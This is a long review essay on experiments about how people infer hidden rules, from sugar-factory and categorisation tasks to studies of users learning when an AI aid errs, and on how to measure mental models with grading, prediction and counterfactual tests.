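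The delay could easily mislead someone who is looking for a rule. Suppose a participant is rude in round 3 and polite in round 4, but gets a hostile reply in round 4 because of the earlier rudeness. If she is looking for a rule, she may conclude that politeness causes hostility and start being rude on purpose. Someone who isn't looking for one has no theory to act on and may repeat whatever seemed to work.

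The searchers also still had to control the simulated person, which may have been part of the problem. In a doctoral thesis, Geddes (1997) gave people different goals on Berry and Broadbent's 1984 version of the task, which used the same equation as the sugar factory. People whose goal was to find the pattern learned even this awkward rule explicitly, while those whose goal was control learned individual instances (particular situations and what had happened in them).

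### Exploring or aiming at a target

In *The impact of goal specificity on strategy use and the acquisition of problem structure* (1996), Regina Vollmeyer, Bruce Burns and Keith Holyoak tested how having a target affects what people learn about a system. Participants adjusted conditions in a simulated tank, such as temperature and salt, and watched how the numbers of several sea creatures changed. Some people tried to reach target numbers from the start. Others first explored the tank to learn how it worked, and received the targets later. The explorers learned more about which conditions affected which creatures. Both groups reached the original targets about equally well, but the explorers did better when the researchers set new ones.

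The sugar factory task shows how having a target can keep people from learning the rule. A player who has just hit a target of 9,000 tons with 900 workers will sensibly hire 900 again. The true rule predicts 2 × 9 − 9 = 9, or 9,000 tons. The mistaken rule that every hundred workers make a thousand tons predicts the same output, so she can't tell from the result which rule is right. A player who was exploring might try 500 workers instead. The mistaken rule then predicts 5,000 tons and the true one about 1,000, so one round would expose the mistake. Like the people in Wason's number task, the player with a target keeps making choices that fit her guess, but she makes them because they also produce the output she wants.

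Poor choice of tests can't fully explain the effect, because it also appears in people who don't choose any. *Observation Can Be as Effective as Action in Problem Solving* compared people who learned by acting on a system with people who learned by watching. Both groups were less accurate when they had a specific goal than when they had a non-specific one, so having a target must also affect what people notice or remember. One reason, according to John Sweller's cognitive load theory, is that constantly comparing the current state with the target uses up mental capacity that could go into learning. In the same experiments, watching was as effective as acting when the instructions didn't push people towards a target. This is encouraging for a loan officer, who mostly watches her aid's verdicts and has few chances to experiment.

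Exploring hurts the performance of people who fail to find the rule. Pretz and Zimmerman, in *When the goal gets in the way*, asked people to predict which way a balance scale would tip. The rule is to multiply weight by distance from the centre on each side, and the side with the larger product goes down. A scale with three weights at the second peg on one side (3 × 2 = 6) and two at the fourth peg on the other (2 × 4 = 8) tips towards the two weights. A non-specific goal led some people to discover this rule. Among those who didn't discover it, people with a specific goal were faster and more accurate on the difficult problems than people with a non-specific one. An average over everyone would hide this difference, since the same instruction can help the people who find the rule and hinder the rest.

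Some specific goals do help people learn rules. *Goal Specificity and Learning*, a review of this research, discusses a theory that whether a goal helps depends on how well it suits what people are supposed to learn. At the bank, "clear forty files by five o'clock" and "predict each verdict before you look at it" are both specific goals. An officer can clear files without thinking about the rule, but she can hardly predict verdicts without testing her beliefs about it.

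### Explaining things to oneself

Results from education research are more favourable. Researchers there usually tell learners to explain the material to themselves and don't mention a hidden rule. In *Eliciting self-explanations improves understanding* (1994), Michelene Chi and colleagues had 14 eighth-graders read a text about blood circulation and explain each line to themselves. Another ten read the text twice. The explainers improved more between a test before the reading and one afterwards.

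Many studies have since found the same thing. In a meta-analysis, Bisra and colleagues (2018) pooled 69 comparisons with 5,917 participants. Learners who explained things to themselves scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65). If scores follow a bell curve, the average explainer would score higher than about 71% of the comparison group.

Learners who explained the material themselves had an advantage of 0.67 standard deviations over those who got no explanation beyond the basic material, and 0.35 over those who were given a ready-made one. They also often spent longer on the task. Their advantage was 0.72 in studies where they did and 0.41 in studies where both groups took about the same time, though this difference could be due to chance.

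The wording of prompts may also matter. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), which summarises the meta-analysis for teachers, lists an effect of 0.87 for prompts to define or elaborate a concept in the material. Prompts about learners' own planning or performance had an effect of 0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but this estimate comes from only three studies.

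Most of this research asks people to make sense of a correct explanation, such as an account of how the heart works, whereas a loan officer using an opaque system sees only its decisions. The closest match in the meta-analysis, learning from a simulation, was the only type of learning task without a detectable benefit, but only two studies used simulations, so this is weak evidence either way. Even with ordinary school material, the benefit may be less dependable than the average suggests. Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, found small to moderate gains on tests given straight afterwards, but weaker evidence that the method works reliably in classrooms.

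### Finding a subtle rule

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, tested the effect of explaining on a task much closer to the loan officer's. Participants saw eight alien robots, four labeled "glorps" and four labeled "drents", and were not told what made them different. Body shape was an obvious but imperfect clue, since three of the four glorps were square and three of the four drents were round. The feet gave a perfect but subtle rule. Each robot's feet had a different shape, but all the glorps' feet were pointy and all the drents' were flat.

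In three experiments, the researchers asked some people to explain why a robot might be one of two types, a glorp or a drent. They compared these people with others who described the robots, said their thoughts aloud, or studied however they liked. Participants then classified new robots and said how they thought the two types differed.

| What the comparison group did | Explainers who found the foot rule | Comparison group who found it |
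|---|---|---|
| Described each robot | 26 of 75 (35%) | 6 of 75 (8%) |
| Thought aloud | 48 of 120 (40%) | 16 of 120 (13%) |
| Studied freely | 17 of 60 (28%) | 8 of 60 (13%) |

Explaining at least doubled the discovery rate each time, although most explainers still missed the rule. Both groups had the same study time, so extra time can't account for the difference. Extra attention to the feet can't either, because in the first experiment the describers mentioned feet more often, but in concrete terms such as "triangle feet". The explainers more often used abstract terms such as "pointy", and only an abstract term could cover all four glorps.

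Explaining seems to have made people less willing to settle for a rule that left two robots out. The effect doesn't seem to come simply from the request for an explanation tipping people off that there was a rule to find. The describers found a rule about as often as the explainers did, though usually the imperfect one about bodies. In the last two experiments, everyone knew they would later have to classify robots. In the last one, explainers thought it no more likely than the others did that a single feature separated the two types.

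Many people look for explanations without being prompted. In the free-study experiment, 23 of the 60 people who weren't told to explain the categories said they had tried to anyway, compared with only 29 of the 60 who were told to. Comparing the two groups therefore understates the effect of actually explaining. Even among people who said they had tried, 14 of the 29 with the instruction found the foot rule, compared with 5 of the 23 without it. Perhaps the instruction made them try harder or for longer. But the people who tried weren't a random sample of either group, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the table.

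The describers were better, however, at telling most of the robots they had studied from similar new ones. In the other two experiments, memory didn't differ measurably between the groups, so it may be that describing improved memory, not that explaining damaged it.

### When the pattern has exceptions

If explaining makes people look for broad patterns, it should hinder learning when a pattern isn't reliable. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested this in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013) with 240 people who learned to sort ten vehicles into two categories. Participants went through the set until they got all ten right or had done 15 rounds. Each vehicle had its own colour, so they could succeed by memorising the colours. The categories also followed a pattern, with one suited to cold climates and the other to warm ones. The pattern always held for half the participants. For the rest, it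 failed on two of the ten vehicles, and which two changed from round to round.

When the pattern always held, explainers learned slightly faster than people who thought aloud, but the difference could be due to chance. When the pattern had exceptions, explainers were slower, and 52% of them never got all ten right, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers knew more about climate and less about colour, even though colour was the only clue that always worked.

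A second experiment found the same harm with a more realistic topic. Its 164 participants learned which of ten people often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted giving, either perfectly or with exceptions. This time the comparison group expected to explain each person's behaviour later, so both groups had reason to think an explanation existed. Explaining made no difference to errors when the patterns were perfect, but increased them when there were exceptions. The extra errors came mainly on the exceptions and persisted through all five rounds, even though participants were told the right answer every time.

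Explaining helped with the robots, even though the body-shape rule also had exceptions, because another rule covered those exceptions. A person bothered by a round glorp could look further and find the pointy feet. The vehicles had no better pattern to find, so people who kept looking for one wasted their time. Exceptions seem to make searching harmful only when no wider rule covers them.

The loan aid is more like the robots. The rule "heavy debt gets people declined" fails for some applicants, but the five-year exemption explains all of these exceptions. An officer who asks why the aid approved a heavily indebted applicant could discover the exemption. If the aid also approved a few people at random, asking the same question would lead her to invent reasons.

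Even then, searching might hurt her accuracy less than it hurt that of the people sorting vehicles. They saw the same ten vehicles repeatedly, so they could reach 100% by memorising colours. A loan officer mostly sees new applicants, and remembering old ones won't tell her which new ones are random exceptions. The best she can do is apply the pattern every time. Williams and colleagues likewise note that ignoring exceptions can help when observations are noisy. The risk is that she replaces a good simple rule with a complicated false one.

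### Why the instruction doesn't always help

How easy the rule is to notice explains much of the disagreement between these experiments. This explanation fits the results with jumbled and orderly letter strings, and with immediate and delayed replies. But it is circular if researchers call a rule noticeable only because people noticed it. Berry and Broadbent avoided this problem by deciding in advance which version had the delay. The robots' foot rule was hard to notice by any ordinary standard, but explaining still helped people find it.

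The foot rule may have been easier to find than a grammar because participants could see all eight correctly labelled robots at once and check any idea against the whole set in seconds. People running the sugar factory had to remember earlier rounds, cope with random variation and notice that output depended on something besides their latest decision. They also couldn't easily repeat a test, because each choice changed the starting point for the next. An officer who reads one file at a time is in a position more like that of the people running the factory. An instruction to look for the rule would probably help her more if she could see fifty past verdicts side by side.

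Choosing their own tests could help people find the rule, since someone exploring the factory can run it with 500 workers and expose a false rule in one round. But people with a target or a favourite theory can also avoid the cases that would correct them.

The results also depend on what researchers measure. Vollmeyer and colleagues' explorers knew more about the tank, but they did no better on the original targets, and their knowledge helped only when the targets changed. Likewise, an officer who has worked out the aid's rule might outperform her colleagues only when the mix of applicants changes.

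## Experiments that ask users of AI to work out its rules

Working out the rules of alien robots or a simulated sugar factory is very different from using a loan aid. A brief search found no experiment in which only some users of an automated aid were told to infer its rules and the two groups were then compared on their stated inferences, mental models, trust and reliance. In the closest experiments, users of an AI write down where it fails, learn rules that someone else has worked out, or test what other users say about it.

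These experiments usually change several things at once. For example, a bank that wanted its officers to understand the loan aid could tell them to look for its rule, or show them well-chosen past cases, such as a new doctor next to a shop assistant with the same debt. It could also give them the answers, by telling them which borrowers repaid or by stating the rule. A training course would probably do all of this, so if the officers improved, the bank wouldn't know which part had worked.

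### Writing a lesson after each case

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, asked people to work out where an AI fails and write it down. They recruited 150 crowdworkers to answer questions about short passages from Wikipedia. For each question, a worker could give her own answer or press a button to use the AI's. The researchers simulated the AI to know exactly where it failed. They sorted the questions into 11 topics and made the AI always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

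Fifty of the workers trained on nine questions, each from a different topic. After answering each one, a worker saw the right answer and the AI's answer. She then saw two related questions and a list of words typical of the topic, and wrote a sentence about when to rely on the AI. Her nine sentences stayed on the screen during a test of 15 new questions, eight of which the AI got wrong. She got no feedback during the test and had to decide whether to use the AI's answer without seeing it.

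A program chose the training questions using a simple theory of how people learn from examples. The theory assumes that someone who sees an AI fail on one case will stop relying on it for similar cases, up to some distance, and otherwise carry on as before. The program repeatedly added whichever example and distance would prevent the most mistakes, provided that the same decision (use the AI or ignore it) was right for every case within that distance. At the bank, the example of a new doctor should cover other new doctors but stop before new lawyers, whom the aid judges correctly. Of the two related questions, one is the least similar case to which the lesson still applies, and the other lies just beyond that limit.

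In a simulated image-recognition task, four such examples raised accuracy from 91% to 96%, but the simulated learners followed the theory perfectly. Only 25 of the 50 human workers correctly described the AI's strengths and weaknesses. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant.

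A second group of 50 also wrote lessons and got feedback, but a different program chose their questions, and they didn't see the related questions or the typical words. Only 14 got the lessons right. Both groups wrote lessons, so the difference must come from the choice of questions and the help in generalising from them.

The third group had no training but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one.

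| Group | Used the AI's answer | Score on own answers | Score on AI's answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with related questions | 55% | 67.6 | 50.7 | 58.2 |
| – wrote accurate lessons | 53% | 73.9 | 53.4 | 62.8 |
| – wrote inaccurate lessons | 59% | 60.6 | 50.0 | 53.5 |
| Untrained, saw the AI's answers | 49% | 57.6 | 57.8 | 57.6 |

Trained workers did no better overall than untrained ones, though the trained workers had less information during the test. They scored higher on the questions they answered themselves, which Mozannar and colleagues take as a sign that they had learned when to rely on their own judgement. But an untrained worker who saw that the AI agreed with her could save effort by pressing the button to use its answer instead of selecting the same one herself. Questions she had got right would then be counted as answered by the AI, which could lower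 untrained workers' scores on their own answers and produce the same difference even if nobody had learned anything.

Workers who wrote accurate lessons about where the AI erred scored nine points higher overall than those who didn't, but most of their advantage came from questions they answered themselves. When they used the AI, they scored 53, only slightly above the 47 they could have expected from pressing the button at random. If they had followed their own lessons, they should have scored close to 100 on the topics they had studied, so they seem to have made little use of those lessons when deciding whether to rely on the AI. They may simply have been more careful readers, which would have helped them both to write good lessons and to answer questions.

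### Learning rules that a program found

Half the workers couldn't infer the boundary even with help, so a natural next step was to find the lessons for them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) did this for a task in which people decided whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light, with advice from an image-recognition model that was right 79% of the time.

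The researchers first recorded how 25 people did the task with and without the AI. A program then searched for groups of similar photographs in which people relied on the AI when they shouldn't have, or ignored it when they should have used it. A language model wrote a description of each group. The program then looked for a photograph outside the group that seemed to fit the description and one inside that didn't, and had the language model revise the description. One description began as highways at night in any weather. After two rounds it specified that the highways were uncongested, which distinguished the group.

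New participants then learned ten of these rules. For each, they judged a photograph, found out whether they and the AI were right, and read the rule and figures on how well people and the AI did on such photographs. They then reviewed the ones they had got wrong. Other participants had no training, but whenever a photograph belonged to one of the groups, they saw that group's description and advice to use or ignore the AI. Others practised with feedback but never saw the rules.

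| What participants received besides the AI's answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.2% |
| Training in the rules | 82.6% |
| Advice with each photograph, no training | 81.4% |
| Both training and advice | 79.9% |
| Practice with feedback, no rules | 80.4% |

Only training in the rules was significantly better than no training. It helped even though everyone, including the untrained, had read a card with some facts about the error boundary. The card listed, for instance, the AI's accuracy as 90% on images with more than five traffic lights and 62% on images with one to four.

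Training people and merely telling them what to do produced results that differ by 1.2 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of either figure, so we can't conclude that training is better. The clearest drawback of the on-screen advice was that it took longer to use. People who relied on it took 8.7 seconds per photograph, while trained people took 5.9. The 2023 study also concludes that practice alone doesn't explain the benefit of training, because practice without rules didn't significantly beat the untrained group. But trained people outscored those who only practised by just 2.2 points, which could also be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the rules added anything to the practice.

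Training made no difference in a second task, where people answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects with help from GPT-3.5, a language model since replaced by much stronger ones. People scored 53% alone, 75% with the AI and 74% with the AI and training. The AI scored 73% by itself, so an untrained person could do well by following it most of the time. Mozannar and colleagues also suggest that the explanations alongside GPT-3.5's answers sometimes showed that it was uncertain. Training should matter more where neither the person nor the AI is clearly better and nothing on the screen indicates a mistake.

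### Rules against examples

Linja's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Explicit Rule Learning*, reports a series of experiments that comes closer to separating examples from rules. Students predicted how a program would label handwritten digits, some of which it misread. In the first experiment, 58 students studied 40 examples for each pair of digits. They were told, "Your job is to learn where the system succeeds and where it fails," and had to infer this from the examples alone.

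The participants learned almost nothing. They predicted 51% of new cases correctly after seeing only digits that the program had read correctly, and 55% or 56% when the examples included its mistakes. Guessing would give 50%. But Linja hadn't chosen the digits to show any pattern, so there may have been little for them to find. Everyone got the instruction, so the experiment can't show whether it made a difference.

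Linja then went through the digits by hand and found patterns in the program's errors. For example, it often read a 4 as a 9 when the top of the 4 was closed. The next three experiments used examples that showed such patterns. Some training included a card with the rule, examples and counterexamples, and how often the rule held. Some included practice, in which students predicted the program's label and got feedback. Each student in an experiment went through all its conditions, with a different pair of digits each time.

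| Training | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 73% | 74% |
| Examples only | 69% | 81% | – |
| Rule card only | – | – | 85% |
| Practice with feedback only | 73% | 87% | 88% |
| Rule card and practice | 73% | 92% | 91% |

Students could infer something for themselves when the examples were better chosen. In the third experiment, examples alone raised their accuracy from 73% to 81%. The card and practice together raised it to 92%. The card used the same examples, so the extra 11 points must come from stating the rule or from the practice. Linja's design can't separate the two effects, because the feedback during practice restated the rule after every answer.

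The highest scores also depended on a favourable test, because from the third experiment on, Linja removed digits to which more than one rule could apply. Untrained students' accuracy rose from 65% to 73% between the second and third experiments, which suggests that the test had become easier. A score of 92% shows that students could apply a clear rule to cases that suited it. They would have done worse on an unfiltered set of digits, where the rules are less reliable.

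Giving people rules had no such advantage in Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, where people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. Some participants read guidelines based on earlier research, such as that invented reviews contain more superlatives and genuine ones say more about the room and its location. Others guessed whether each of ten example reviews was genuine, then saw the right answer and a model's prediction with the most important words highlighted. After either kind of tutorial, people were right about 60% of the time, compared with 86% for the model behind the tutorials. People did better with training than without it, although not every tutorial's benefit was statistically significant, and no tutorial was measurably better than another.

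The kind of rule probably explains why Linja's students gained so much more. It's easy to see whether a 4 has a closed top, and that one feature is often enough to determine the answer. A superlative is only weak evidence that a review was invented, and a reader has to weigh dozens of such clues. Some clues also look arbitrary. The word "Chicago" pointed to an invented review, although all the hotels were in Chicago. People who have never stayed at a hotel tend to name the city because they can't describe the details, but readers can't learn this just from seeing the word highlighted.

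When Lai and colleagues also gave people help from the model during the test, their accuracy rose above 70%. This suggests that people still couldn't do the weighing on their own after the tutorials. In another experiment, people learned more from a simple model than from a more accurate neural network, perhaps because the simple model's patterns were easier to grasp. The tutorials taught people to recognise invented reviews, not when the model was wrong, so these experiments don't directly test knowledge of an error boundary.

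Linja's last experiment taught people about a system's failures and measured their trust in it. The 47 students watched videos from inside a Tesla running "Full Self-Driving" software and predicted what the car would do next. Each student learned two of four rules about the car's faults, which concerned driving in the wrong lane and hesitating after a stop. Students made better predictions about the faults they had studied than about the others. Their average trust rating fell from 3.07 before the training to 2.87 after it and 2.70 after the test.

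Linja expected this fall in trust, because all the rules described failures. But every student had some training and watched the same kinds of failure in the test, so the fall could have come from learning the rules or from seeing the car go wrong. Trust fell slightly less among students with above-average test scores than among the rest (10% against 14%), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The students never had to decide whether to take control of the car, so the experiment can't show whether they would have come to rely on it more appropriately.

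### Testing what other users say

Users of a real system often hear about its rules from colleagues, who may be wrong. Do, Brachman and colleagues, in *Evaluating What Others Say* (2024), studied whether checking such claims improves people's mental models. Their system turned a written request, such as one for an email whenever someone registers for an event, into an automated workflow. The 39 participants did one of three things:

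- Fifteen read three claims from earlier users, judged whether each was true, and tested it by writing three requests of their own and seeing what the system produced. They then judged the claim again.
- Eleven read and judged the claims but couldn't test them.
- Thirteen saw no claims. They tried to write requests that would produce particular workflows.

Before and after these tasks, everyone rated how much they agreed with ten statements about the system, some true and some false. On a scale where 7 is a perfect mental model, the average score rose from 4.51 to 4.99 among people who tested claims and from 4.58 to 4.68 among those who aimed for particular workflows, but fell from 4.83 to 4.66 among those who only read the claims. After adjusting for starting scores, Do and colleagues found that testing claims was significantly better than only reading them. Its advantage over aiming for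 a workflow was weaker and could be due to chance.

Testing did not measurably improve people's judgements of whether the claims were true. Only four of the 15 changed any judgements, but the group's average confidence in its judgements rose. Some may have tried only requests that fitted the claim, as people did in Wason's number task. For example, one false claim was that requests in the passive voice worked best. Someone who tested it with three passive requests could see all three succeed without finding out that active ones worked just as well.

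In a final task, 80% of those who had tested claims produced the right workflow, compared with 64% of those who had only read them and 54% of those who had seen none. The groups were small, so these differences could be due to chance.

People who tested claims saw what the system did with nine requests, while those who only read claims saw nothing new, so the testers may have learned more just because they used the system. The people aiming for particular workflows are a fairer comparison, because they used it too. They differed from the testers much as people with a target differed from explorers in Vollmeyer and colleagues' tank experiment. Testers reworded a request without changing its meaning 41 times, while the people aiming for workflows did so 7 times. But the testers also had other users' claims to start from, which may have helped them decide what to try.

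### Did the instruction itself help?

None of these comparisons changes only the instruction. The table shows which side of each comparison received each ingredient.

| Comparison | Told to infer | Well-chosen cases | Feedback | Rule supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues (2021): two ways of teaching lesson writers | Both | Both, but different | Both | Neither |
| Mozannar and colleagues (2021): lesson writers and untrained workers | One | One | One | Neither |
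| Mozannar and colleagues (2023): training in rules and no training | Neither | One | One | One |
| Linja, experiment 3: card with practice and examples only | Both | Both | One | One |
| Lai and colleagues: worked examples and no tutorial | Neither | One | One | Neither |
| Do and colleagues: testing claims and only reading them | One | Neither | One, as system outputs | Both, as claims that might be false |

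The choice of cases and the help in generalising from them together account for the difference between 25 and 14 accurate sets of lessons. Stating a rule and practising it clearly helped Linja's students when the rule was easy to apply. The results show only that the instruction isn't enough by itself, since students who had it and a set of unsorted examples did barely better than chance.

A small change to the lesson-writing experiment would isolate the effect of asking people to work out when the AI fails. Two groups would see the same nine questions, feedback and related questions, but only one would get that instruction. The researchers would have to give both groups equal time and hide the written lessons during the test, or the lesson writers might do better just because they had more time or notes to read. They would also need to ask both groups afterwards what they thought the AI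 was good and bad at, because some people in the other group would probably have looked for a pattern anyway.

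## Does the number of stated inferences show understanding?

To find out whether an inference instruction worked, an experimenter has to measure what people understood, and the easiest way is to ask them what they noticed and count the inferences they state. Suppose two loan officers, Ruth and Omar, have each watched the aid for a month. Ruth writes down eight inferences. She says the aid declines people whose debts exceed 40% of their income and marks down renters, the young, the self-employed, the unmarried, parents, people who want large loans and people who apply late in the month. Only the inference about debt is right. Omar writes down two inferences. He says the aid declines people whose debts exceed 40% of their income, but ignores debt if they have held a job for over five years. Both are right, and together they make up the whole rule.

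| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 8 | 2 |
| Right statements | 1 | 2 |
| Share of statements that are right | 1/8 | 2/2 = 1 |
| Share of the rule covered | 1/2 | 2/2 = 1 |
| Right minus wrong statements | −6 | 2 |

Ruth knows half the rule and has added seven false claims to it, but she looks four times as knowledgeable as Omar if we count only stated inferences.

### Counting and grading

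A researcher who grades statements against the true rule needs both shares in the table. A cautious officer who states only the debt limit makes only right statements but covers just half the rule. A guesser can cover much of the rule by luck. Suppose the application form has ten fields and the aid uses two of them. Someone who has learned nothing and names eight fields at random will name 1.6 of the two on average, which is 80% of the rule, and will name both 62% of the time. But on average only 20% of her statements will be right, however many she makes. Requiring details such as the 40% figure would also make lucky hits rarer.

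Subtracting the number of wrong statements from the number of right ones, as Kulesza and colleagues did, penalises guessing more directly, but it can penalise guessing too much. Ruth's score of −6 is lower than the 0 of a colleague who wrote nothing, although Ruth at least knows about the debt limit.

Talkative people can raise their count without guessing. An officer might write that the aid declines nurses with heavy debts, plumbers with heavy debts and students with heavy debts. All three statements are roughly right, but a colleague would learn less from them than from Omar's one sentence about debt.

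The number of inferences people state also depends on how the researcher asks for them. People are more likely to give eight answers if the form has eight blank lines. Mozannar and colleagues' crowdworkers, including those who had misunderstood the AI, all wrote nine lessons because the procedure required nine.

The number of stated inferences is an especially unreliable measure of understanding when a study tests an instruction to make inferences. Officers who are told to "work out how this aid decides" also learn that the experimenter wants inferences, so they may write down more of them without understanding the aid any better. Comparing counts would then make a useless instruction look successful.

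Some statements also matter more than others. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a programmer who believes that an AI coding agent can't read the files named in .gitignore, a list of files for version-control software to ignore. If she is wrong, she may unknowingly send sensitive data to another company, and nine correct beliefs about the agent wouldn't make up for that mistake.

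### Prediction and counterfactual tests

Prediction tests avoid many of these problems, because an officer doesn't have to write anything and can't raise her score by adding guesses. But the score depends on which applicants the tester picks. If the aid approves nine applicants in ten, someone who has learned nothing can score 90% by always answering "approve". If Ruth predicts from the debt limit alone, she will do well as long as few applicants combine heavy debt with a long-held job. But if the tester picks 20 applicants and ten have that combination, she will score 50%, while Omar will score 100%. People can also predict well from a rule that has nothing to do with the real one, as some of Popowski and colleagues' participants did.

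In a counterfactual test, the officer has to say what change would flip a verdict. A badly chosen set of cases can make this an easier test of the rule, even though it sounds like a harder one. If the aid declined an applicant because he owes 50% of his income and has been in his job for three years, Ruth would correctly say that he should cut his debt to 40%. The same answer works for every applicant the aid declines, so she could get all of those cases right without noticing the exemption. To expose this gap, the tester has to rule out that answer ("suppose he can't change his debt") or ask about someone the aid approved. If an applicant owes 50% and has six years in his job, only a person who knows about the exemption can say that a recent change of job would have made the aid decline him.

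People generally do worse on counterfactual tests than on prediction tests. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people were less accurate when they had to flip an AI's classification of wines or mushrooms than when they had to predict it. The participants studied explanations of the AI, either as a tree of yes/no rules or as a list of weights, so they were applying a model they had been given rather than inferring one.

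The arithmetic behind the weights suggests why. To get a total score, the user multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The sign of the total determines the answer, so someone making a prediction only has to judge whether the total is above or below zero, and a rough impression is often enough. Someone who wants to flip the answer by changing one feature needs to know how far to change it:

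change needed = −(total score) ÷ (weight of that feature)

In an earlier round of interviews, one participant did this for a mushroom. The total was about 290 and the weight for height was about 90, so he had to reduce the height by a little over 3 and chose 4. When the weights weren't on the screen, he found it hard to know where to begin. Other participants skipped the calculation and repeated a change they had made to an earlier mushroom or wine.

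A counterfactual test therefore reveals gaps that a prediction test would miss, such as knowing which features matter but not how much. But people can also fail it because they are bad at division. And Bin Rawshan and colleagues let people choose which feature to change, so some may have relied on one powerful feature, as Ruth could with debt.

### Predicting a pattern without being able to describe it

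Grading people's statements carefully would be enough to measure their understanding if they could always put what they know into words. *On the complexity of forming mental models* (Kendall and Oprea, 2024) tested this with sequences of letters. Participants saw twelve inputs, each an a or a b, and each followed by an output, x or y. A fixed rule with no randomness produced the outputs. Participants then predicted the outputs for twelve more inputs without feedback. Kendall and Oprea counted someone as having found a model if at least 11 of the 12 predictions were right, which would happen by guessing about 0.3% of the time.

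Finally, participants described the rule in words. Kendall and Oprea told them that there was a one in ten chance that a future participant would have to predict outputs from the description alone. If that happened, the writer earned 35 cents for each output the future participant got right. This discouraged padding, because vague or irrelevant statements earned nothing. The researchers translated each description into a formal rule to decide whether it was correct, without seeing the true rule or the writer's own predictions.

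The table shows results for five of the eight rules, from the 99 people whose sequences fitted only one simple rule.

| What the outputs did | Predicted them | Described the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alternated, whatever the inputs | 76% | 69% |
| Were always y after a and x after b | 64% | 56% |
| Changed after a, stayed the same after b | 22% | 19% |
| Changed after one letter, took a fixed value after the other | 35% | 20% |
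| Followed a more elaborate mixture of the same kind | 29% | 8% |

Across all the rules and both versions of the experiment, people described the rule correctly 65% as often as they predicted successfully. One person who had just predicted successfully wrote, "I'm sorry, you're on your own with this one." Others said there was probably no rule.

The descriptions also give direct evidence against measuring understanding by counting statements. About 17% of them were more complicated than any of the true rules, and almost none of these descriptions fitted even the twelve outputs their writers had already seen. They made many claims, most of which were wrong.

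Kendall and Oprea conclude that much of what people learned was implicit, meaning they could use it without being able to state it. Effort could explain some of the gap, since describing a rule is more work than typing x or y, and 23% of the responses said only that the writer didn't know. Kendall and Oprea excluded people who never described any rule correctly from the 65% figure, in case they hadn't tried, and report similar results with those people included. But someone who described the easy rules may still have given up on the hard ones.

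In the sugar-factory research, practice improved people's control of the factory but not their answers to questions about it. *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) also found that verbal instruction improved people's answers, but improved their control only when they also had to talk while they did the task. Talking without instruction improved neither. A researcher who used only one of these measures would have concluded that either practice or instruction was useless.

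### Tests that miss what people know

David Shanks and Mark St. John objected to this kind of evidence in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (1994). They argued that a failed verbal test shows that knowledge is unconscious only if the test covers the knowledge people actually used and is sensitive enough to detect everything they consciously know.

Research on artificial grammars often didn't meet the requirement to ask about the knowledge people actually used. People who judged strings by their letter pairs would fail a question about the grammar but might have correctly answered one about the pairs.

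Open questions can easily miss some of what people have inferred, because people leave out what they are unsure of or think too obvious to mention. An officer may write only that "debt matters". If the experimenter then shows her two similar applicants, one owing 35% and the other 45%, and asks which the aid is more likely to decline, she may pick the right one and explain why. But more specific questions give hints. An officer who is asked "does time in the job matter?" learns that it might, and she can guess the answer.

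Kendall and Oprea's results are open to the same objection. One participant who predicted successfully wrote that b always gave x, and that a gave y "randomly", but only after two or more a's in a row. Kendall and Oprea present this as a failed description, but the participant clearly knew, consciously, when the output could change. All-or-nothing grading gives no credit for that, so some of the 35% shortfall is probably partial knowledge that people could put into words.

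The sugar factory is a more detailed example of a test that asked about the wrong things. Berry and Broadbent found that people who controlled the factory better tended to answer fewer questions correctly. The relationship was negative in nine of ten conditions, but statistically significant only in one condition and in the average of all ten. Some psychologists took this negative relationship as a sign that people have two learning systems that interfere with each other.

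Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, proposed a simpler explanation, which is that good players encounter fewer of the factory's possible situations. There are 12 possible outputs and 12 possible workforce sizes, which makes 144 combinations. A player who stays on target keeps seeing the same few, while a poor player sees many more. Afterwards, players answer questions such as what happens if the factory has just made 6,000 tons and they hire 900 workers. The answer is 12,000 tons, but a good player may not have been in that situation since the first few rounds, if ever.

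To test this, Buchner and colleagues had 38 students run the factory for two blocks of 30 rounds. In the second block, students who hit the target more often did see fewer different combinations (a correlation of −0.40), and those who saw more combinations answered more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.37). The correlation between hitting the target and answering questions correctly was only −0.10, which could be chance.

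Buchner and colleagues had expected this weak result, because someone who works out the equation will do well at both and someone who learns nothing will do badly at both. They used a statistical method to separate ten such students from the other 28, and among the 28 the correlation was −0.73. But the method sorted students by the same two scores, so removing those who were high on both or low on both was bound to make the correlation more negative. The method did not use the number of combinations, which among the 28 was still related to both scores in the way Buchner and colleagues had predicted.

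In a second experiment, students whose target changed in every block answered fewer questions than students with a constant target (8.2 of 24 against 9.7), even though they saw more combinations (39.5 against 31.1). Perhaps they met each situation too rarely to remember it. The explanation therefore works for people with a constant target, but people who see more of a system don't always have more to report.

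Anyone testing a loan officer should check which cases she has seen. An officer who handles only car loans for people with secure jobs may score badly on questions about heavily indebted newcomers because she has never seen such a case. Her score then reflects the cases she was given and is weak evidence of her ability to infer a rule or put it into words.

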